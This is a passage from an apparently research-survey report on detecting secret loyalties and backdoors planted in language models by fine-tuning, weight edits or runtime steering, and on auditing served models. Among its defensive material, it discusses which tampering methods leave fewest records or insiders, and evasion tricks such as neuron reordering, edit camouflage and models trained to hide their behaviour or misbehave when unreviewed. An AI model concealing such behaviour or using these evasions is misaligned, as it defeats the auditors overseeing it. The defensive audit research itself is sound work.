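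*Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes another approach for defenders, a way to identify and monitor behaviors that fine-tuning has added to an open-weight model, without access to the fine-tuning data. Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026), in *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, propose using steering to repair backdoored models. The negative result in *Ghost Hunt* is evidence against one easily obtained source of steering directions and against applying the same push to many models, but it doesn't rule out other uses of steering as a remedy.

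It provides even less evidence about whether steering can install a backdoor. Switching off an unknown behavior is harder than adding a known one, because the person adding a behavior chooses both the condition and the response.

### The people and records each method needs

A secret loyalty stays secret only if few people know about it and the records don't reveal it. The ways to change a model differ in both respects:

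| Method | Who has to take part | What an investigator could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Planting texts in public training data | Possibly nobody inside the company | The texts, if the company kept its training data |
| Fine-tuning | Someone with access to the training data or the training system | The examples, training logs, saved copies of the model |
| Weight edit | Someone who can replace the stored model file | A file that no longer matches the original |
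| Steering | Someone who controls the serving software | A vector file, the code that applies it, a history of code changes |

Banerjee and Aarne consider tampering with training data the main danger. Outsiders can plant texts on public websites, but can't control whether they survive filtering or have the intended effect. Fine-tuning data is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs an insider, who can see how the filters work. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less carefully than public data.

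They give low priority to direct changes to the weights because these are relatively easy to detect, but their examples are crude. Setting many weights to zero is easy to see, and adding random noise causes a sudden rise in prediction error compared with earlier copies of the model. Microsoft's edit changed only a handful of neurons and passed standard evaluations, so it would probably show neither sign. Their proposed defense against swapped model files would still catch it. If a company signs each saved version of its model and checks the signature before use, even a tiny edit causes a mismatch.

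Steering leaves the model file untouched, so the signature would still match, and it may leave little or no training data to inspect. Auditors would then lack the evidence that helped most in two studies. Dataset monitoring was the most effective check on the Qwen loyalty, and the Foundation for American Innovation cites an experiment in which auditors found a hidden goal only when they had both the weights and the training data. With a steered model, auditors would need the serving code instead, which they don't usually ask for.

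But steering works only while the code that applies it is running. Fine-tuning and weight edits are saved in the model's file, so the person responsible can then delete their tools and leave the company. A steering vector has to be on every machine that serves the model and remain in place through software updates, and someone has to build a new one whenever the company replaces the model. In a large company, many engineers work on that software, and any of them might ask what the extra code is for. When xAI changed Grok's prompts, it published the change. A company that did the same with its steering code would leave little room for a secret vector.

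The number of people needed also depends on who is behind the change. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need, while junior researchers work directly with the data and the weights and attract less attention. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes the leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk, especially once they have replaced employees with AI systems that obey them. A chief executive could then order those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal without anyone else knowing. This would work with any of the methods in the table, and fine-tuning would then need no more human accomplices than steering.

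Records help only if they are available to someone with a reason to check them. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that US government agencies have good reason to search for loyalties to a company or a foreign state, but little reason to look for loyalties to the executive branch they belong to. It proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress.

At the other extreme, one employee at a small company that hosts an open-weight model for its customers may control the weights and the serving software alone. That person could steer the model without help, but could also fine-tune it alone, delete the training data and serve the result. Steering would mainly save them the work of collecting examples, and nobody has yet shown that it would work for a loyalty of the kind trained into Qwen.

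## Finding an edit when the weights can be inspected

An auditor with a copy of a model's weights can ask whether someone changed the model, what the change does, and whether it was deliberate. A reference model, a trusted version of the same model from before the suspected change, makes it easy to tell whether anything changed. For each matrix W in the reference and W′ in the suspect model, the auditor computes

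Δ = W′ − W.

If every weight difference Δ is zero, the two files hold the same model, and any steering has to come from the software that runs it. If some Δ isn't zero, the models differ, but harmless fine-tuning also changes weights. The subtraction doesn't show what billions of small differences do together, or why someone made them. A company that trains a new model from scratch has no earlier version to subtract.

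### The pattern a direct edit leaves

ROME adds a matrix uvᵀ to one of the model's weight matrices, so an auditor who has the unedited model can recover the change, Δ = uvᵀ, by subtraction. If u is [0.8, 0, −0.6] and v is [1, 2, 0], the rows of Δ are [0.8, 1.6, 0], [0, 0, 0] and [−0.6, −1.2, 0], all multiples of [1, 2, 0]. Full fine-tuning changes nearly all the entries and is very unlikely to leave this pattern. A merged rank-1 LoRA adapter does leave it, so the auditor can tell that the change has rank 1 but not which method made it.

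A strong edit can stand out even without reference weights to compare against. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into rank-one pieces and sorts them by strength. Suppose the original matrix has the rows [1, 0] and [0, 2], and an edit adds 9 to the top left entry. The edited matrix has the rows [10, 0] and [0, 2], so it splits into pieces of strength 10 and 2. Deleting the stronger piece removes the edit, but it also removes the original 1.

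In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared these pieces with ROME's edits to four models. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest piece pointed in almost the same direction as the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3 8B, because the edit to Llama was spread over several of the strongest pieces.

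They then deleted up to 15 of the strongest pieces and checked whether the model's next word matched the original model's again. At best, the words matched for 94 percent of the edits in GPT-2 XL, 80 percent in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B, where about a quarter of the edits still worked. After one attempted reversal, Qwen still attributed the BMW 5 Series to Nissan. After another, GPT-2 XL no longer gave the edited answer that National Highway 45 is in Venezuela, but it placed the road in Mexico instead of Georgia, its original answer.

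To find out what an edit had inserted, Youssef and colleagues trained a model to read the edited matrix:

1. Make 600 edits with a known method and save the edited matrix from each.
2. Put one of these matrices into the model and feed the model five meaningless tokens, the same ones every time.
3. Train the other weights in that layer until the model responds with the answer that the edit inserted, such as "Paris".
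4. Put in a matrix from a new edit and read the response.

For ROME edits, the method recovered the inserted answer 99 percent of the time in GPT-2 XL and 91 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B. Qwen's accuracy was 87 percent on kinds of facts missing from the training edits. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the method recovers "Paris" but not "Space Needle", so the auditor still has to find out which subject was edited. Recovering the answer doesn't require the original matrix, but all 600 training edits start from it. Whoever builds the tool therefore seems to need the original model at least once, and could then also find the edit by subtracting the original weights from the edited ones.

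The same deletions offer a rough test of whether a matrix contains an edit at all. On 100 unrelated Wikipedia texts, deleting different numbers of strong pieces produced an average of 1.37 different continuations per text in unedited GPT-J and 2.46 in edited GPT-J. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.36 and 1.84. These differences are encouraging, but we can't tell from averages how often the test would flag an unedited model.

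### Old facts under new ones

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for something that all edits have in common. They trained a single mask, a fixed set of positions to set to zero in the edited matrix, on 3,000 edits about different facts. They applied it to edits outside the training set, in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. The mask zeroed between 4.5 and 15.3 percent of the matrix. With it applied, the models again preferred the original answer for 68 to 82 percent of the edits, depending on the model and on whether ROME or MEMIT had made the edits.

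If such a crude intervention brings an answer back, the edit can't have erased it. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edit writes such a strong signal into the residual stream that attention in later layers picks it up at the expense of the original fact. The ROME-edited model gave the new answers suspiciously high probabilities, averaging 87 percent, while GPT-2 XL had given the original answers an average of 4.5 percent. When the researchers applied the mask before editing, the success rate of edits fell from 98 to 38 percent.

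*Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes weight edits as hard to reverse without the original model. The results on Qwen partly support this. The mask also depended on the original model, because training the mask penalized any departure from that model's behavior. An auditor can often recover single facts but shouldn't count on recovering all of them.

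An auditor who already suspects a particular fact can use two other methods. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2025), also by Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, trains a simple classifier on a model's activations and output probabilities to distinguish edited from unedited facts. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) splits the question into unusual tokens (for example, "unhappiness" could become "unh" and "appiness") and can detect an edit and recover the earlier answer without the original model. This probably works because the edit responds to the activations that the usual tokens produce. Both methods require a list of facts to check, so neither helps an auditor who doesn't know which facts to suspect.

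### Why a disposition is a harder target

The reading tool works because its designers know in advance which editing method was used, which matrix to read, and that the right response is a word or short phrase. They can also make hundreds of practice edits with known answers. A disposition to favor one company, by contrast, has no single answer to recover. Someone could also install it in many ways, and practice examples made with one method may not resemble the changes another method makes.

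The permanent changes that suit dispositions better do leave patterns of their own. If someone wrote a steering vector into a bias term, then b′ − b = αv, so an auditor with a reference gets the vector itself. Without a reference, b′ is just another list of numbers. Removing a direction leaves a pattern that requires no reference. The edited matrix is W′ = (I − vvᵀ)W, and because v has length 1,

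vᵀW′ = vᵀW − (vᵀv)vᵀW = 0.

Every column of every edited matrix therefore has a zero dot product with v. Normal training is unlikely to produce matrices that all lack the same direction, so an auditor could search for a direction missing from all of them. Rounding would leave tiny values instead of exact zeros, and someone hiding the edit could add a little of the direction back. These patterns follow from the formulas, and they identify a direction but don't explain what it does.

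*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) tests whether auditors can detect backdoors installed with Lazarus, an editing method that reprograms dormant neurons, much like the Microsoft technique described earlier. Two AI auditors each received one complete model at a time. They could run it and inspect its weights, but had no reference model and no hint about the trigger. OpenAI's Astra found more of the edits than the other auditor. It declined to reach a verdict on nearly every clean model, which avoided false accusations but meant that it almost never cleared a model. A second detector, which measured the sizes of the weights around each neuron in the last feed-forward block, could also identify the edits. Its designers chose some of these measurements to match the patterns Lazarus creates, so it might miss edits made with another method.

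### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

Fine-tuning spreads a change over many weights, so it is often easier to compare what two models compute. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models with 1 to 32 billion weights on 10,000 texts that had nothing to do with their fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged

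δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

over all the texts. This is the difference-of-means recipe with two models in place of two sets of texts. They then translated δ into words and also used it as a steering vector. One model had learned to love cats by training only on lists of numbers. Its δ translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering with δ turned a joke about a barista and a physicist into one about "cozy cat coffee".

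An AI investigator with this information scored more than twice as high at describing the general purpose of the fine-tuning as investigators that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as high on specific details. But all 33 models in the study were trained on narrow data, and mixing in unrelated texts mostly removed the trace. This sometimes weakened the trained behavior too, but a developer trying to hide that behavior might accept the loss. Minder and colleagues warn that models like theirs may not realistically represent broader fine-tuning.

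The comparison should work especially well on a steering vector written into a bias term. This edit adds αv at every token, so δ equals αv just after the edited layer, whatever the text. A disposition installed this way would be easier to find than the same disposition trained on mixed data. This is still a prediction, because the study tested only fine-tuned models.

*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' output probabilities to find tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. It found hidden training objectives in harder cases where the activation method failed. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin ran both methods and a weight comparison on the same backdoored versions of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model. To compare the weights, they split Δ into rank-one pieces, took the strongest directions, and translated these into words with a matrix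 that approximates the effect of the later layers. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, a good method puts "whale" near the top of its list of words.

The best version of the weight comparison ranked a word naming the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. In half of these settings, the researchers had penalized the model during training for differing from the original on ordinary text. The penalty pushed these words far down the lists from the activation and output comparisons but barely affected the weight comparison.

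The weight comparison has its own weakness, because neurons in a feed-forward part have no fixed order. Suppose two neurons have the output vectors [1, 0] and [0, 2]. Swapping them, along with the weights that feed them, leaves the model's behavior unchanged, but subtracting the original output vectors from the new ones gives [−1, 2] and [1, −2] instead of zeros. Petrowitsch and colleagues hid backdoors from the weight comparison by reordering neurons this way, while the other two methods still worked. None of the methods they tested withstood both kinds of evasion.

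Their most useful contribution may be a set of controls. For each backdoored model, they trained a harmless one on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method that searched the weights for the trigger ranked it just as high in the harmless models as in the backdoored ones. The method had found a phrase the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning, whether or not that phrase activated a backdoor. Without the controls, these results would have looked like successful detections. The researchers also knew which words to look for when they scored the lists, which a real auditor would not.

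False alarms are a problem for feature-based comparisons too. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once to find features that only one of them has. Fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction, making an old feature look new, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which recommends treating every apparently new feature as a hypothesis. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports finding a feature that influences the trained behavior in all 10 fine-tuned models, compared with 4 to 6 for rival methods. It describes the rivals' failures as false positives of 40 to 60 percent, but most people would call them misses, because the methods found nothing useful in those models.

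### AuditBench and honesty steering

An auditor may also have a model's weights without suspecting any particular behavior. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares tools for this situation on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, making up citations or subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The researchers installed each behavior by training on either example conversations or invented documents describing a model that behaves this way. They then trained each version not to admit its behavior, using one of two procedures, one tougher than the other.

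An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 percent. It had another model write many varied openings for the examined model to continue as plain text, and it didn't use the examined model's internals.

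Tools that used the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models trained on documents with the milder concealment training, but lowered it by almost 4 points on models with the tougher concealment training. Steering toward honesty reduced overall success to 22.3 percent. The steered models often admitted to misconduct they had no tendency toward, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads.

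Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, later built a better honesty tool. They had an unaltered Llama 3.3 70B answer questions about its own mistakes in 50 invented scenarios, honestly under one instruction and evasively under another, and trained a probe on the difference. One of their two methods works much like a clamp with a gate. If a token's honesty score s is below a threshold m, the software raises it to a target t, and otherwise it does nothing:

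h′ = h + (t − s)v if s < m, and h′ = h otherwise.

With a threshold of 0.6 and a target of 1, a score of 0.5 rises to 1 and a score of 0.9 stays the same. The investigator found the hidden behavior about 83 to 91 percent of the time with the new methods, compared with 42 to 44 percent without steering and 35 to 39 percent with the original tool. Herbster and colleagues credit both the selective steering and their new examples. The result also shows that a vector computed from a trusted model can still work after someone else fine-tunes that model.

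The test covered only the models trained on documents, the easier half of AuditBench. Their training included thousands of descriptions of their own behavior, which they could repeat once steering made them more likely to disclose it. A model that acquired a slant through a changed bias term would not have been trained on such descriptions and might have nothing to disclose. Every model in the test also had a hidden behavior, so the experiment doesn't show how often the tool would elicit a convincing confession from a model with no hidden behavior.

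### Training as a test

Two more recent methods detect hidden behavior by training a model and examining what it learns. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) starts with a clean public model related to the suspect, though not necessarily its direct ancestor. The clean model is trained to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behavior. The auditor then runs both models on a broad set of other prompts and looks for any where they still differ.

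One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the group about Harry Potter showed the largest disagreement, although none of its prompts met the exact condition. An auditor could therefore get close to the trigger without guessing it. The method gave a clear signal when the researchers supplied the trigger itself to each of eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Its signal for political censorship in a DeepSeek model was weak, and no relevant group ranked in the top ten. If a trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, it has no related subjects that could lead an auditor to it.

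Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. They conclude that an attacker can't escape detection this way without sacrificing the backdoor. But in one of their versions, the backdoor still worked 48 percent of the time, enough to do a lot of damage, while the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, where an auditor who reads only the top ten would miss it.

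The method misses constant steering. A steering vector written into a bias term affects every ordinary prompt, so the clean model learns to imitate it and the disagreement disappears. The researchers acknowledge that behaviors without a narrow condition are outside the method's scope. Minder's group compares activations to look for shifts that appear on all texts, so an auditor with a reference model could run both methods.

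Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train the suspect itself on examples of a behavior they suspect, but let only a small, random share of the trainable numbers change. The idea is that a model with a hidden tendency needs less training to show it openly. They measure

R = (score after limited training) / (score after full training).

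If the behavior scores 32 out of 100 after limited training and 50 after full training, R is 32/50, or 0.64. R had this value for pretending to have run code, which a 35-billion-weight Qwen model sometimes does, when only 5 percent of the numbers could change. R was 0 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had not found in this model.

The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger. In five specially trained 8-billion-weight models, the bad behavior appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten attacks designed to expose the behavior produced it no more often in these models than in harmless counterparts, but limited training distinguished each model from its counterpart. The method also distinguished seven 14-billion-weight AuditBench models from the original, using examples that were merely related to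 the hidden behavior. For a model skeptical of AI regulation, these were examples of dismissing a company's internal safety checks. But the researchers had chosen these seven models partly for how clearly they showed their behaviors.

The auditor needs to suspect the right sort of behavior, because each set of examples tests for only one. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a behavior or raises a false alarm. The method also depends on the share of numbers allowed to change, since no model learns anything if the share is too small and every model learns the behavior if it is too large.

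### Reading weights as plain text

In November 2026, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an AI model can find tampering in another model just by reading its weights (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*). They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two small language models, 190 million each, as text files. Astra could read and write files but not run code. The researchers told it that one of the two models was poisoned, meaning it wrote gibberish whenever it met a certain keyword.

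Astra picked the right model in all 10 runs when the poison had been part of the training from the start. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the clean model on poisoned examples, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, and random guessing would do at least that well about 17 percent of the time. In the first case, the two models had also been trained separately, so their weights differed far more.

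Astra never found the keyword, and its explanations were wrong. In the easier case, it noticed that a few rare tokens had vectors that looked trained, and mistook these tokens for the trigger. The tokens probably came from the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. In the harder case, it mostly concluded that the model had learned to stop writing early.

Astra compared pairs of add-ons for a Qwen model of 0.8 billion weights and identified the malicious personality, a liar or a scammer, in 23 of 32 pairs. Guessing would do at least that well only about 1 percent of the time. When one add-on in a pair contained a backdoor, Astra did no better than guessing. For now, an auditor with a reference model would learn more by subtracting its weights from the edited model's than by asking Astra to read the weights. An AI auditor that can also run code, as in the Lazarus test, is a more realistic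 prospect.

### How the methods compare

All of these methods need access to the suspect model's weights, but they differ in what else they need and in how well researchers have measured their false alarms.

| Method | What else the auditor needs | Prior knowledge | Weights in tested models | Evidence on false alarms | Changes tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit reading (Youssef and colleagues) | Hundreds of practice edits | Editing method | 1.5–8 billion | Only averages for clean matrices | Edited facts |
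| Shared mask (Holmov and colleagues) | Original model, to train the mask | Editing method and matrix | 1.5–7 billion | Not a detector | Edited facts |
| Weight comparison (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Reference model | Target word, for scoring | 4 billion | Harmless controls exposed false detections | Fine-tuning |
| Activation comparison (Minder and colleagues) | Reference model | None | 1–32 billion | All suspects had narrow training | Fine-tuning |
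| Honesty steering (Herbster and colleagues) | Honesty vector from a trusted model | A hidden behavior exists | 70 billion | No innocent suspects | Fine-tuning |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Clean related model | None, but broad test prompts | 7–9 billion | Ranks prompts without a verdict | Mostly fine-tuning |
| Limited training (Kane and colleagues) | Control models or behaviors | Examples of the behavior | 8–35 billion | Rates not established | Fine-tuning and natural behaviors |
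| Reading as text (Goworek and colleagues) | A clean or harmless counterpart | One of two is bad | 0.19–0.8 billion | Forced choice between two | Poisoned training, fine-tuning |

The methods tested on direct edits look for facts or, in the Lazarus study, hidden triggers, while those tested on dispositions look for the effects of fine-tuning. No study here tests whether a slant or loyalty can be found after someone installs it by writing a steering vector into the weights. That case matters most for the argument's third premise, that internal edits are hard to find afterward. The formulas suggest that such a vector would be quite easy to find with a reference model, unless the developer disguised it with other changes. There is little evidence on whether it could be found without one.

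### Whether anyone meant it

A model's weights can't show what its developer intended. The Qwen model that pretends to run code and a Gemma model that expresses distress in long conversations both stood out under limited training, although nobody is known to have planted either behavior. In the Chinese models, activation matching showed that the response to politically sensitive subjects came from training after the base model, but Haselhorst and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish that anyone installed it on purpose. The training data might show more, as it did for the loyalty that black-box audits mostly missed.

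A direct edit is somewhat better evidence of a deliberate act, because ordinary full fine-tuning is very unlikely to produce a rank-one change in a single matrix. The purpose may still be innocent, since companies can use the same methods to correct outdated facts. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) shows that outsiders can work out what an edit was about from a published weight update. It proposes that policymakers require "edit auditability", so that independent bodies can check whether an update contains only the corrections its maker claims. The paper also describes a way to camouflage edits so that attackers can't extract private information from them, but a developer could use the same method to hide what an edit was about.

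## Finding steering in a model that is only served to users

Serving software can steer a model without changing its weights, so inspecting the weights won't reveal this steering. An auditor has to examine the running service, usually with only black-box access.

Companies sometimes change a deployed model's behavior without changing its weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of Grok with an altered system prompt. The company blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

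### Why answers don't reveal the cause

In the conceptual paper *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026), a consultant, asks what an outsider can learn about the cause of a slanted answer. The slant could come from the training data, a hidden system prompt, documents the assistant retrieves, a steering vector, or software that adjusts the model's scores just before it picks the next token. Camargo calls this the inference attribution problem, where "inference" means running a trained model, and proves a result for a simple version of it.

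Suppose a model can give two answers about a company, one favorable and one unfavorable, each with probability 0.5. An auditor questions the public service and measures 0.7 and 0.3. The company may have trained a different model that produces these probabilities by itself. Or the weights may still produce 0.5 and 0.5 while the serving software adjusts the scores. If P is the probability the model gives an answer and Q is the one the company wants, the software adds

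s = log(Q / P)

to that answer's score. A model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so adding s multiplies the probability by Q/P. Here the software adds 0.34 to the favorable answer's score and −0.51 to the other, which multiplies the probabilities by 1.4 and 0.6 and gives 0.7 and 0.3. The same formula works for any target, provided it doesn't require an answer that the original model would never give.

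Any given answer is equally likely from either system, so asking more questions cannot tell them apart. The proof covers changes to the final scores, and Camargo extends it to activation steering only by analogy. But the conclusion holds exactly for the earlier conversion of a steering vector into a bias term, because the model gives the same answers either way.

This result applies to an outsider who has only the answers. Camargo acknowledges that published weights, token probabilities, response times or access to the company's records can narrow down the cause. If a hosting company claims to serve a public model, an auditor can run the published file and compare the outputs. A difference would show that the company isn't simply running the published weights normally, but the cause could be a swapped model, a hidden prompt, coarser rounding or a steering vector. Outsiders can't make this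 comparison for a closed model because they have no file to run.

Detecting a shift and locating its cause are separate tasks. A slant affects users the same way whatever its source. The source matters when someone has to be held responsible, because training data can be lopsided by accident, whereas someone has to add a steering vector to the serving code. Camargo doesn't claim to have evidence that any major provider does this.

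### How many answers an auditor needs

Suppose a reference system gives favorable answers 50 percent of the time and the served system 55 percent. The number of answers an auditor needs from each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.55, n is about 1,560. Detecting the shift from 50 to 70 percent in the earlier example takes about 90 answers, while detecting a shift from 50 to 51 percent takes about 39,000.

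An auditor who knows where to look can detect a steady slant of five points, because 1,560 answers are easy to collect. Detection is much harder when the slant affects only some subjects. If it appears on one question in ten and the auditor doesn't know which, the overall rate moves by half a point and the test needs about 157,000 answers from each system. An auditor who tests 100 subjects separately, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, should expect about five false alarms from a system with no slant.

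Camargo suggests a test for commercial slants that needs no reference system. The auditor repeatedly asks the assistant to compare brand A with brand B, then brand B with brand A, and checks whether it keeps recommending the same one. This removes the effect of order but doesn't show that the preference is undeserved, since one product may be better.

### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

Researchers have built more general tests, mostly to catch companies that charge for one model and secretly serve a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the usual situation, in which a user can query the service and has access to a trusted version of the promised model. The tests look for any difference between the two, so in principle they could detect steering too.

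In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 ordinary prompts once to the service and 100 times to a trusted copy of the model. For each prompt, they use the copy's predictions to score how unusual the service's answer is, then rank it among the copy's 100 answers. These ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest if the two models are the same, but bunch up if the service is altered.

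The results most relevant to steering are for hidden system prompts that tell the model to ignore its safety rules, because these also change behavior without changing the weights. The researchers varied the share of requests that went to the altered model from none to all. Averaged over that range, the test's detection rate was between 86 and 90 percent for all six combinations of model and prompt. The test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data. It mostly missed models whose weights had been rounded to 8 bits, which changes behavior very little. It might miss a weak steering vector for the same reason.

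A difference between two systems can also be trivial. When Zhu and colleagues tried a rival test that compares answers character by character, it flagged one provider's Mistral model every time. The provider's software left out the space at the start of each answer. Once the researchers put the space back, the share of tests that flagged the model fell to 21 percent.

### Watching for a change

An auditor without a trusted copy of the model can still compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the probabilities the service reports for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers compare averages. In tests on open-weight models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking one service hourly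 would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

The researchers monitored 189 services from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so the nature of most changes remains unknown. It also requires token probabilities, and only 23 percent of the services the researchers could reach through the marketplace OpenRouter reported them.

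*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model without seeing its token probabilities. The method is to find inputs on which the model's two best next tokens are almost exactly tied, then collect answers with the sampling temperature set near zero. At that setting the model chooses the highest-scoring token almost every time, so even a tiny change can break the tie. Suppose both tokens have the same score and some alteration raises one by 0.01. At the normal temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50 to only 50.25 percent, which would take an enormous number of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995 percent, so a handful of answers is enough.

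Over 23 days, this method found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a switch from a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. The paper also mentions infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that worsened Claude's answers for weeks before anyone found them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

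Nobody has tried either method on a steering vector, but both should work on a constant one, because it alters the model's activations on every input, even a single letter such as "x". A gated vector that acts only on political questions would leave the answer to "x" unchanged. Both methods detect changes, so if the company was already steering the model when monitoring began, they would not detect the steering until it stopped.

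### When honest changes look like fraud

A served model can behave differently for legitimate reasons. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied coding assistants, whose providers may change the system prompt, the sampling settings or the amount of reasoning without changing the model. They ran a Qwen model with 27 billion weights in nine such configurations and applied six existing tests. Every test wrongly flagged an honest provider in at least one configuration. Three, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, always did so when reasoning was switched off.

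The problem came from comparing each service with a single standard configuration. When Lu and colleagues did this with their own measurements, they wrongly accused honest services running the Qwen model 68.6 percent of the time. When they compared the same measurements with all nine permitted configurations, the rate was 1.4 percent. Collecting more data made the single comparison worse, because it made innocent differences easier to detect. Across several models, the rate of false accusations based on the assistant's behavior rose from 23.7 to 37 percent as the amount of testing quadrupled.

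*AgentProv* (2026) tried to avoid the problem by testing which of several equivalent tools a model picks, on the theory that a new system prompt changes the wording of answers more than the choice of tool. In Lu's experiments, the test exceeded its permitted false-positive rate in all 18 settings and flagged 20 percent of honest services even in the standard configuration.

CertClaim requires the provider's claim to list the permitted configurations. It rejects the claim only if no single configuration on the list can explain all the evidence. In the same 18 settings, it kept false accusations within the limit and separated honest services from substitutes with an average AUC of 0.992. It did worse on blends of a model and a close relative.

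One kind of substitute that CertClaim reliably caught was a model altered to stop refusing requests. If the alteration removed the refusal direction from the weights, as is usual, the model gives the same answers as one whose serving software removes that direction at runtime, so CertClaim would have detected the runtime version too. This only covers a strong, general change in behavior, and the test couldn't distinguish the two versions.

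All these tests need a reference that the party being tested doesn't control. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares a reseller's version of a closed model with the developer's official service, and Lu's group uses the same reference for closed models. This comparison can expose a reseller who steers the model, but not a developer who does, because the official service is then steered too and a reseller who passes it on unchanged will match it.

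### Judging the answers themselves

When there is no trustworthy reference, an auditor can have people or another language model read the answers for signs of manipulation. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested how well language models do this. They defined ten kinds of hidden intention, including political manipulation, covert promotion of products, false claims of expertise and unsafe code. They then instructed two small models to produce equal numbers of answers with and without each kind. A judge who sees only the text faces the same task whether a model was instructed, as in this study, or steered.

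Some judges received a description of the manipulation to look for, while others were only asked whether the answer contained any hidden intention. The table shows how often four of the judges flagged a harmless answer and how often they missed a manipulative one.

| Judge | False alarms, kind described | Missed, kind described | False alarms, no description | Missed, no description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
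| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 18% | 10% | 27% |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% |

Without a description, o3 missed more than half of the manipulative answers, while Claude Opus 4 flagged two thirds of the harmless ones. Giving a judge all ten descriptions at once helped only partly, since o3 still missed a third. GPT-5.4 missed more than the older GPT-4.1. All four judges are older than the best models of late 2026, so current ones may do better.

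These error rates are much more serious when manipulation is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are manipulative and GPT-4.1 is told which kind of manipulation to look for. It catches 88 of them but also flags 990 of the 9,900 harmless answers, so only about 8 percent of the answers it flags are manipulative. Without that information, only about 4 percent are. The researchers consider their test easy because the manipulation was obvious and fit into a single answer.

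This is a strong argument against relying on a judge to pick out individual bad answers, but an auditor looking for a slant can use the judge differently. A constant vector would affect most answers on its subject, so manipulation wouldn't be rare there. The auditor can also compare how often the judge flags two systems. In the example, the judge flags 10.8 percent of answers from the manipulated system and 10 percent from a clean one. Telling these rates apart takes about 24,000 answers from each system, which is a lot but feasible. The comparison also requires a clean system, which brings back the earlier problem.

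### Whether the model can tell

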